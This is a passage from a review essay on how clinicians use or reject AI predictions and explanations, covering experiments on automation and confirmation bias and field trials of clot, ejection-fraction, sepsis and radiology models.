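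The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians as a group would have done better by copying its estimates.

To measure how far each participant moved toward the model, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

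weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

It is 0 if the clinician ignores the model and 1 if the clinician adopts its estimate. The average was 0.65 when clinicians saw the estimate alone and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, and the difference was again not significant.

Nicolson and colleagues assessed reliance by comparing the model's error on each image with the error of the clinician's first estimate. A clinician over-relied by moving toward a model estimate that was less accurate than their own, and under-relied by failing to move toward one that was more accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them. When explanations were present, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Under-reliance is only possible when the model is more accurate, and this model was much more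 accurate than the clinicians on average, so the difference does not necessarily mean that they were too sceptical.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. When the explanations appeared, one participant's average error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. A participant who had agreed with the model on 97% of images said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This person stopped looking at some of its predictions, agreement fell to 69%, and the average error rose by 4.4 days. This looks a lot like false rejection, with the clinician turning away from useful estimates because the reasons for them were unconvincing. However, someone who thought the explanations were occasionally "completely off" improved by 7.1 days.

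With ten participants, it is hard to say why some benefited and others did not. Their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the changes. Participants' confidence rose at each stage, including the last, where accuracy did not clearly improve. Clinicians who used AICare also became more confident without good evidence that they were more accurate. Nobody is trained to date a pregnancy by eye, so the sonographers had less established knowledge to defend than a kidney specialist has about cystatin C.

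Explanations seem to help more when they resemble the clinician's own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared dermatologists' accuracy when they saw only a model's predictions with their accuracy when they also saw explanations. In the main experiment, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% with explanations (p = 0.018), and the gain did not depend on the dermatologists' experience. The result is encouraging for explanations in general, but it is little evidence about unfamiliar associations, which by definition cannot be explained in terms the clinician already uses.

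Other experiments with explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it.

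Researchers have measured trust much more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that assessed whether explanations affected clinicians' trust, and 24 of them reported a positive effect. Only six studies assessed safety. Two of those reported a benefit and two reported harm.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. They can lead to opposite mistakes about an unfamiliar association. A clinician with automation bias accepts the association because the model used it. If a clinician has already formed a different view of the patient, confirmation bias can lead them to ignore the association because it is unfamiliar,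 while accepting equally weak evidence for their original view.

The two biases can also work together. Clinicians who see the model's answer before forming their own may adopt it and then try to confirm it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that advice may anchor doctors to a diagnosis in this way and direct their attention to X-ray features that fit it.

To detect automation bias, researchers give clinicians wrong advice and look for switches from a right answer to a wrong one. They also need to know what clinicians would have answered without the advice, so they either ask for an answer first or compare with cases that have no advice. To detect confirmation bias, researchers give correct advice that contradicts the clinician's first answer and look for clinicians who fail to switch. An experiment that uses only wrong advice cannot detect confirmation bias, because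 everyone who ignores the model will appear to have good judgement.

A mistake of either kind is not proof of a bias. Suppose that a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a model does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

- model right, clinician wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases
- clinician right, model wrong: 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases

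The model is therefore right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%. A clinician with no other information should switch to the model's answer every time, and will be wrong in 27% of those switches. If an experimenter showed this clinician only the model's errors, this sensible policy would look like severe automation bias.

For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the same calculation shows that the model alone is right in 8% of cases and the expert alone in 18%. The model is therefore right in only 31% of disagreements, so this expert should usually keep the original answer. Jackson and colleagues similarly found in their review that experienced clinicians were generally less willing to accept advice but often had less to gain from it.

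A better test of confirmation bias is whether clinicians judge the same evidence differently depending on what they already think. Researchers could show the same explanation to doctors who lean toward a diagnosis and doctors who lean against it, then ask both groups how convincing it is. None of the experiments described here did this, so they provide only indirect evidence about confirmation bias.

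Gaube and colleagues' experiment shows why the comparison group matters. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor received inaccurate advice on two randomly chosen cases and accurate advice on the other six. Half the doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had determined all of it.

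Radiologists diagnosed X-rays about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. The researchers chose at random which cases had inaccurate advice, so the advice must account for this difference. But no one diagnosed an X-ray without advice, so the figures combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

The same problem affects the paper's figures for individuals. Gaube and colleagues call doctors susceptible if they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors did. Some of them would have missed the diagnosis without the inaccurate advice. A doctor with an even chance of getting each case wrong would get both wrong a quarter of the time, whatever the advice.

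Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Clinicians who say they distrust a model may therefore still follow its advice, and studies that measure trust only by asking about it would miss this.

In an early study, *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) presented physicians with an imaginary calculator that estimated the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* notes that the study used physicians' intended behaviour as a proxy for trust. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that, among 170 physicians, explainability was strongly associated with understanding and trust, and 88% preferred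 output with an explanation. However, the study did not ask how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. It also could not detect automation bias or confirmation bias, because it did not measure whether trusting the calculator led to better decisions.

### A model that treated old age as pneumonia

In interviews, clinicians said they would distrust a model whose reasons made no clinical sense. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They trained some models to rely on irrelevant facts about the patient. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

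The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the participants saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. Each participant assessed nine cases, and HealthDay News (2023) reports that two had no model input and served as a baseline.

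Baseline accuracy was about 73%. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an explanation. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the researchers measured a baseline, this fall is good evidence of automation bias in the group as a whole. Harm from bad advice was also easier to detect here than among the doctors Xu and colleagues tested, who started at 11.5% and so had far less accuracy to lose.

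The explanations were heat maps. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted areas outside the lungs, including bones whose low density indicated the patient's age. A clinician who understood this should have seen that the model was not basing its predictions on signs of pneumonia. But the explanations did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

This seems hard to reconcile with the Zurich resident who became suspicious as soon as white blood cells appeared on a chart. One likely reason is that the chart was easier to question. It was labeled with the laboratory value, so the resident could ask whether that value belonged there, whereas a bright patch over a collarbone has no label indicating that the model is using age. Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

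A second possibility is that the clinicians judged the diagnosis rather than the reasons for it. Pneumonia is a common cause of respiratory failure in an 80-year-old, so the prediction was plausible even though its basis was not, and a busy reader may not have examined that basis. The clinicians in Zurich had no separate diagnosis to judge, only a risk score and the factors behind it.

The trial also used an association that clinicians know well. Old age is a risk factor for pneumonia, but the model treated it as nearly sufficient for the diagnosis. The trial therefore shows that clinicians can accept a shortcut based on a familiar fact, but it did not test an unfamiliar one, which might have made them more suspicious. It also relied on written cases, and examining the patients might have helped clinicians correct some of the errors.

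### Treatment advice that clinicians could not account for

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for four past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded what the clinicians decided when the advice they were given departed from normal practice. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learned from past treatments and their outcomes. It sorts patients into 750 groups according to their condition and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

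The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. Each participant treated one patient without advice and three with it. The first recommendation came as plain text, the second with a feature attribution chart, and the third with a comparison of alternative treatments.

Participants chose the same treatment as the model in about 42% of the decisions where they saw its advice. Participants who saw no advice chose that treatment 33% of the time, so the 42% is not an acceptance rate, and the advice accounts for at most a modest change. Explanations did not increase agreement, though participants rated the advice with the feature chart 0.83 points more useful than the plain text on a seven-point scale.

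Sivaraman and colleagues studied what participants said as they worked and found four patterns in how they responded to the advice. Seven participants ignored it in every decision. Twelve "negotiated", for instance by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or giving the fluids first and waiting to see whether the vasopressor was needed. Three either accepted a recommendation whole or dismissed it, depending largely on how sure they felt. Two were influenced at least partly in every decision. An experiment that allowed participants only to accept or reject the advice would not record the negotiating that half of these clinicians did.

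Eight participants said they expected the model to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. Another had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, and was surprised that the chart featured blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. A third could not see why low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, and decided against the advice.

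This last decision goes beyond the reactions in the interviews because the clinician rejected a recommendation over an association that made no sense to them. The objection was reasonable, and the chart could not have resolved it. The chart showed which measurements had placed the patient in a group, but the recommendation depended on how earlier patients in that group had fared after different treatments, and the chart did not explain why one treatment should work better.

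Nobody can say whether the rejection was correct, because the best treatment for these patients is unknown. Sivaraman and colleagues mention evidence that early vasopressors could benefit some patients, so advice that contradicted the guidelines was not necessarily bad. The participants who ignored the model often criticised its recommendation without revising their own assessment. That could be confirmation bias, or the right response from an expert with knowledge of sepsis that the model lacks.

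Participants' decisions matched what most of the senior physicians had chosen 63% of the time without the model's advice and 50% of the time with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and participants always saw the conditions in the same order. Only six of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the senior physicians' choice fully matched the model's, so the unfamiliar advice may have unsettled some clinicians without persuading them.

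*Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, a study of a common heart rhythm disturbance, gives a further hint of false rejection. Its interpretation is that cardiologists tended to trust their own experience when it conflicted with the model, and that knowing the model was more accurate may not have been enough to change their minds. Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians have also rejected advice in live use when it conflicted with their first judgement.

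### Separating familiarity from truth

None of these experiments measures how well clinicians distinguish a genuine unfamiliar association from a spurious one. To measure that, researchers would have to vary whether an association is familiar independently of whether it is true, and no published experiment seems to do so. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, but familiarity is not among the factors they describe. Their search ended in May 2025 and excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so a smaller or more recent experiment may exist.

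The closest design is in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Doctors chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and then with the same dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling the patient's features and their contributions to the dose, and did not tell the doctors. This is a good test of whether doctors read explanations at all, because only the explanation changes.

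Experts reviewed the shuffled explanations and made sure that none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation, so every strange explanation was false. A doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unfamiliar, and the experiment could not show that this doctor also rejects discoveries. A better design would use four kinds of association.

| | Genuine association | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
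| **Familiar to clinicians** | A known risk factor that predicts the outcome at many hospitals | A known risk factor whose apparent effect comes from one hospital's record-keeping |
| **Unfamiliar to clinicians** | A laboratory value with no known link to the outcome that still predicts it elsewhere | A laboratory value that predicts the outcome only where staff order the test for their sickest patients |

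Rejecting the association is a false rejection in the left column, and accepting it is a false acceptance in the right column. The experiment would measure both errors for familiar and unfamiliar associations.

Researchers would first need associations whose status they know and the participants do not. They could take candidates from one hospital's data, test them at several others, and examine how staff ordered and recorded each measurement. A separate panel of clinicians would then rate how familiar each association is. Collecting these ratings before the experiment would avoid the circularity that weakened the AICare comparison.

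Participants would read about a patient and estimate the patient's risk. They would then see the model's estimate and the association behind it, and revise their own estimate. For comparison, some participants would see the model's estimate without the association. The strength of the association, the gap between the model's and clinician's estimates, and the appearance of the display should be similar in all four conditions. Otherwise, clinicians might seem to reject unfamiliar associations when they are really rejecting extreme predictions.

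Clinicians also have to be making the same decision throughout the experiment. A genuine predictor can justify monitoring a patient more closely even when it is a bad reason to prescribe a drug. In an experiment about treatment, an association that predicts well but misleads treatment would be classed with the artefacts, because acting on it would be a false acceptance.

Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians accept the associations at these rates:

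| | Genuine association | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 80% | 60% |
| **Unfamiliar** | 40% | 20% |

For unfamiliar associations, the false rejection rate is 60% and the false acceptance rate is 20%. These clinicians would look careful in an experiment that included only artefacts, because they reject 80% of the unfamiliar ones, but stubborn in one that included only genuine associations. With all four cells, we can see that they accept genuine associations 20 percentage points more often than artefacts, whether familiar or not, and that unfamiliarity lowers their acceptance of both by 40 points.

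If clinicians accepted 80% of familiar genuine associations but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, whether genuine or artefactual, they could not tell unfamiliar discoveries from unfamiliar artefacts. An experiment that compared only familiar genuine associations with unfamiliar artefacts would miss this, because the difference between 80% and 30% would suggest that clinicians have excellent judgement.

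Clinicians would probably be bad at telling genuine associations from artefacts if the display gave them only the name of a laboratory value, because they can't tell from the name whether the association holds at other hospitals. The experimenters could therefore randomly give half of the participants further evidence, such as external validation results or a description of when staff order the test. If the gap in acceptance between genuine associations and artefacts were larger in that group, this would show that the evidence improves clinicians' judgement. If acceptance rose equally for both, the evidence would only have made the model more persuasive.

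The experiment would not need to be very large. If 80 clinicians each assessed 16 cases, four from each cell, there would be 320 decisions per cell. If those decisions were independent, an acceptance rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The true uncertainty would be larger because each clinician makes several decisions and many clinicians judge the same association. With only four associations per cell, one unusual association could change the result a lot, so adding associations would probably help more than recruiting more clinicians.

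Half of the associations in this design are artefacts, which may be more than a clinician meets in practice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* provides a precedent for an even split, since the model's list of ten diagnoses contained the right answer in eight of 16 cases. Participants who noticed that so much of the advice was bad might become unusually suspicious. Researchers could reduce this risk by withholding the correct answers until the end.

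## What happened when such predictions reached patients: field studies and trials

The experiments used past or written cases, so a wrong answer could not harm anyone. On a ward, clinicians also have to consider how acting on a prediction might affect the patient. Sometimes this matters more than whether anyone knows why the prediction holds.

### Blood thinners for children

In *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (2023), Walker, French and colleagues tested a model that estimates a child's risk of developing a blood clot in a vein while in hospital. Their trial, CLOT, covered 17,427 admissions to the children's hospital at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Software randomly assigned each admission to usual care or the intervention and recalculated every child's risk daily.

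Some of the model's inputs have a well-known connection with clotting, such as cancer, an earlier clot, or a central line (a tube in a large vein). The connection is much less obvious for others, such as the variation in size among red blood cells, whether staff had measured the child's blood gases, and whether they had consulted an infectious disease specialist. The last two record what staff did, so they probably stand in for how ill the child was. The model still predicted well. In the control group, its AUC was 0.80, and 50 of the 58 children who developed clots had a predicted risk above its 2.5% threshold.

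The ward teams did not see the risk score. On weekdays, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) read the records of flagged children in the intervention group and ruled out those unsuitable for a blood thinner. For the rest, the haematologist spoke to the team and recommended preventive heparin. If the team asked, the haematologist explained what had raised the child's risk. The haematologists made 287 recommendations, and the teams followed 74 (25.8%).

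Clots developed in 77 of the 8,717 admissions in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 of the 8,710 in the control group (0.7%). The intervention group did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Several teams refused because they feared that heparin would make the child bleed. Others expected the child to go home soon or to have the central line removed within a day, or had a consulting specialist who advised against treatment. Walker and colleagues describe no objections to the model's inputs or to the lack of a mechanism. The teams had little chance to raise any, since the advice came from a colleague and they saw no list of predictors. They seem to have been refusing the drug, so the low uptake is poor evidence that clinicians distrust unexplained predictions.

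It is hard to say whether they were too cautious. Of the 932 flagged children in the control group, 50 (5.4%) developed a clot, so if every flagged child had been given heparin, about 19 in 20 would not have needed it. Three of the 74 treated children had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding. Walker and colleagues conclude, partly from earlier studies, that serious bleeding is unlikely when doctors choose the patients properly. Their own 74 cases are too few to establish this, because even if heparin caused major bleeding in 4% of such children, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

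The trial would probably have failed to reduce clots even if every team had followed the advice, although Walker and colleagues think low uptake was the main reason it failed. Only nine of the 77 clots in the intervention group occurred in children whose teams had declined heparin. If every team had agreed and heparin had prevented all nine, the group would still have had 68 clots, compared with 58 in the control group. Another 55 of the 77 clots occurred in flagged children for whom nobody recommended heparin, either because no haematologist reviewed records at weekends and on holidays or because the haematologist had ruled the drug out.

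### An ultrasound as the next step

Clinicians face a different choice when the recommended step is a test. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reported a trial called EAGLE. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pumps out with each beat. A low ejection fraction, defined here as 50% or less, is treatable, but doctors often miss it because many patients have no symptoms. The model, a neural network, uses an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG) to estimate whether a patient's ejection fraction is low.

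Doctors can't reliably check such a prediction by looking at the ECG. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a related model that looks for several kinds of structural heart disease. Thirteen cardiologists read 150 ECGs and were right 64.0% of the time alone and 69.2% with the model's output, while the model was right 77.3% of the time. Doctors can instead check the prediction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that measures the ejection fraction directly and does the patient no physical harm.

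EAGLE randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the model's results or to continue as usual. The teams cared for 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG for any reason. The model flagged about 6% of these patients, and clinicians in the intervention group got an email suggesting an ultrasound for those flagged.

| | Usual care | With the model's results |
|---|---|---|
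| Flagged patients who had an ultrasound | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Flagged patients newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| All patients who had an ultrasound | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients newly diagnosed | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the additional scans found disease. Among flagged patients, the model's results led to 11.5 more scans and 5.0 more diagnoses per 100 people:

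5.0 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 43%

This assumes that the extra diagnoses came from the extra scans, and both differences are uncertain, so the true figure could be much lower. By comparison, about 38% of the flagged patients whom clinicians scanned under usual care had a low ejection fraction (14.5 ÷ 38.1). The patients whom clinicians would not otherwise have scanned were apparently no less likely to have the condition than those they chose to scan.

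CLOT changed more decisions per recommendation than EAGLE when each is compared with its control group. In EAGLE, 49.6% of flagged patients had an ultrasound when clinicians were alerted, but 38.1% had one without any alert, so the alert accounts for 11.5 percentage points. In CLOT, clinicians followed 25.8% of recommendations, and 231 children in the intervention group received preventive treatment, compared with 154 in the control group. The 77 additional treatments amount to about 27 for every 100 recommendations. The raw rates of 49.6% and 25.8% therefore don't show that clinicians follow a model's advice more readily when the next step is harmless. CLOT's larger effect is perhaps because a haematologist who has read the patient's record is more persuasive than an automatic email.

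The harmless step between prediction and treatment makes a clearer difference when the model is wrong. In EAGLE, a false alarm leads to a normal scan. If the scan shows a low ejection fraction, the doctor treats that finding, and how the network detected it no longer matters. In CLOT, a false alarm means that a child who was never going to develop a clot takes heparin for days, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the drug prevented anything.

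### Why half of the flagged patients had no scan

It is surprising that clinicians did not order the ultrasound for more patients if it is harmless and can confirm or rule out a low ejection fraction. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 clinicians who had used the model in EAGLE. They came from the five care teams that had followed the model's advice most often and the five that had followed it least.

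Many of the clinicians' objections concerned particular patients. One clinician received alerts for people with known heart disease and, after the first couple, "started almost disregarding" them. Another got an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure. For someone in cancer treatment, a slightly weak heart may not be the most urgent problem. Clinicians also did not know what to do about patients who had already had an ultrasound, or whether to act on an ECG that another department had ordered.

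Clinicians also described drawbacks to the scan. One mentioned having to tell a patient that the result was normal but had cost several thousand dollars. Another said that an alert arriving outside an appointment meant an extra half-hour phone call. Some worried that more scans would delay scans for patients who needed them urgently.

Clinicians raised the model's opacity mainly as a difficulty in talking to patients. One was uneasy about phoning someone to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". Others welcomed the help, including one who admitted that they would have missed the diagnosis. Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences between the themes raised by teams that usually followed the advice and those that usually did not, so clinicians' comments were again a poor guide to their behaviour.

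Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that clinicians in EAGLE varied widely in how often they followed the tool's advice, and that those who often followed it were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who seldom did. This is to be expected, because following the advice meant ordering the test used to make the diagnosis.

### Later electrocardiogram trials

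Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan who were not under a cardiologist's care. Doctors in the intervention group saw an on-screen alert when the model flagged a patient, and again they diagnosed more cases (1.5% of all patients, compared with 1.1% in the control group).

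Doctors who saw alerts found more patients with a low ejection fraction without ordering more scans. They ordered an ultrasound for 231 of 629 flagged patients (37%), while doctors who did not see the alerts ordered one for 248 of 583 (43%). The scans found a low ejection fraction in 79 patients in the alert group (34.2% of those scanned) and 50 in the other group (20.2%).

Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted doctors to consult cardiologists, who then made better choices about which patients to scan. Consultations for flagged patients rose from 23.5% to 29.3%, but the researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the data. The increase also seems too small to account for such a large improvement in yield. If the explanation is even partly right, though, some doctors dealt with a prediction they could not evaluate by asking a cardiologist.

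A third trial, *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024), tested ECG screening, together with a digital stethoscope, in pregnant women and new mothers at six Nigerian hospitals. Every woman in the intervention group had an ultrasound at the start, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would have acted on the model's results.

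Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the three trials. Screening increased new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one additional diagnosis for every 204 people screened. They describe the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but rate it low in their table. The lower rating seems more appropriate, because the trials had different follow-up periods and the Nigerian one did not test the ECG model alone. They repeated their search in September 2026 and found no further completed trials and two in progress.

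Nobody has yet shown that the additional diagnoses help patients live longer or stay out of hospital. In the Taiwanese trial, 30-day mortality was almost the same with alerts (4.3%) as without (4.5%). Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to detect such benefits.

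A follow-up test can help only the patients who take it. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which a model selected people at high risk of atrial fibrillation for diagnostic testing. Of everyone selected, 5.63% were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disturbance, compared with 4.93% under usual care, a difference that was not significant. Of those who took the test, 9.41% were diagnosed. People who attend testing may differ from those who don't, so the 9.41% figure may exaggerate how well screening would work if everyone attended.

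A normal ultrasound doesn't fully refute the ECG model's prediction either. Bollmann and colleagues describe earlier research in which people flagged by such a model despite a normal ultrasound were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be early warnings. Like the Zurich clinicians, a doctor with such a patient has a prediction of raised risk but no sign to check it against.

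### Sepsis alerts that waited for symptoms

Clinicians have much less time to check a prediction about sepsis. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses about TREWS, a machine-learning system their American community hospital had used for at least six months. The clinicians were generally positive about it and much preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which followed fixed rules and often repeated itself.

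Most of the clinicians could not say how the new system worked. Some thought it checked measurements against set thresholds, like the old one, but it had learned combinations of risk factors from past records. The clinicians did not believe that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it, or they knew how its developers had tested it.

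After clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team gave feedback on an early version, the developers set TREWS to hold back its alerts until there was an indicator that one of the patient's organs was failing. By the time an alert appeared, the doctor could usually go to the bedside and find something wrong. TREWS may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that clinicians can do without explanations.

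Henry and colleagues think this delay probably contributed to clinicians' trust, and that clinicians might have rejected predictions that came too early to verify. The study could not test this because it had no comparison group that received earlier alerts. (The paper lists the company Bayesian Health among its authors' affiliations.) The clinicians' acceptance of TREWS is weak evidence of how they would treat an unverifiable prediction, because the developers had removed many of the alerts that would have been hardest to verify.

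The delay could be dangerous, because sepsis can kill quickly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used the TREWS alert system. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they did not. If faster confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients. But response times were not randomised, and clinicians may have been slower with complicated patients who were more likely to die anyway.

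The study also measured time lost after the alert, whereas the developers' choice to hold back accurate alerts delays care before it. No one seems to have measured how many hours are lost this way or what happens to patients during them. If those hours matter as much as the later ones, patients die because accurate alerts are held back.

Earlier alerts are useful only if the model is accurate at that point, and some models are not. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic. Its reported performance was 87% when researchers used data from the whole hospital stay, but 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so earlier alerts would have helped very little.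 Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and they may have missed little useful information as a result.

Some TREWS clinicians told Henry and colleagues that they would want evidence from clinical trials before acting on an alert for a patient without symptoms. Others would need to see cases in which someone dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. Such cases are hard to obtain from a system that waits for symptoms before alerting, because clinicians never see its early predictions and can't learn whether they come true.

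Trials can show whether alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% when they did not.

### Radiologists and the chance to look again

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. Each department had a neural network whose output came with no explanation. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the model's output. In all three departments the output usually differed from their opinion, but only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly changed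 their minds.

The lung model circled each spot that it classified as a nodule, a small growth that may be cancerous. The radiologists checked each circled spot by scrolling through neighbouring slices of the CT scan to see whether it continued as a blood vessel, adjusting the contrast, and comparing it with earlier scans. One radiologist called the model "mission-critical". Another, who had missed three of the circled spots, added two of them to his report and rejected the third.

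Radiologists reading mammograms could also look again at the areas the model marked, but they usually dismissed them after a quick glance. They each evaluated over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient, and the model marked a lot of tissue that they had already judged harmless. "I blow so many things off," one said. If a radiologist was worried about an area that the model had not marked, they would still go ahead with the biopsy.

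The third model estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists normally do this by finding the closest match in a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The model gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists could not see how anyone would arrive at so precise a figure. One asked, "How does it know?" They could only compare the same X-ray with the same textbook again, and they rarely changed their estimate. Published studies had found that in over 95% of test cases the model agreed with paediatric radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal, but this did not help them with a disagreement about a particular child.

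Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that good performance figures alone do not make professionals rely on an opaque model, and that professionals also need some way to relate its outputs to their own knowledge. The case of the lung radiologists supports this, but the departments also differed in workload, image quality and how useful the model was, so it is difficult to say which factor was responsible. The study also concerns opacity more than missing mechanisms, since radiologists know why a lung nodule may be dangerous and only had to decide whether the circled spot was one.

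### Cost, checking and timing

| Prediction | Next step | How clinicians could check it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in a child | Heparin, which can cause bleeding | No test shows that a clot will form | Followed 26% of recommendations |
| Low ejection fraction, EAGLE | Ultrasound | The ultrasound itself | Scanned 50% of flagged patients (38% without alerts) |
| Low ejection fraction, Taiwan | Ultrasound or a cardiologist's opinion | The ultrasound itself | Scanned 37% of flagged patients (43% without alerts), but consulted cardiologists more |
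| Sepsis, TREWS | Examine the patient, then treat | Signs at the bedside | Entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts |
| Lung nodule | Look again at the scan | Many views and earlier scans | Often changed their opinion |
| Abnormality on a mammogram | Look again at the image | Same images, little time | Mostly ignored the model |
| Bone age | Revise the estimate | One X-ray and a textbook | Rarely changed their opinion |

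The percentages are not directly comparable. Entering an evaluation of a sepsis alert commits a clinician to much less than giving a child heparin does, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

The bone-age case helps to separate the risk of acting on a prediction from the possibility of checking it. Revising an estimate by a few months poses no immediate risk to the child, yet the radiologists seldom did it, so low risk does not seem to be enough to get clinicians to act on a prediction. The mammogram case suggests that being able to check the prediction isn't enough either if the clinician has no time or expects most alarms to be false.

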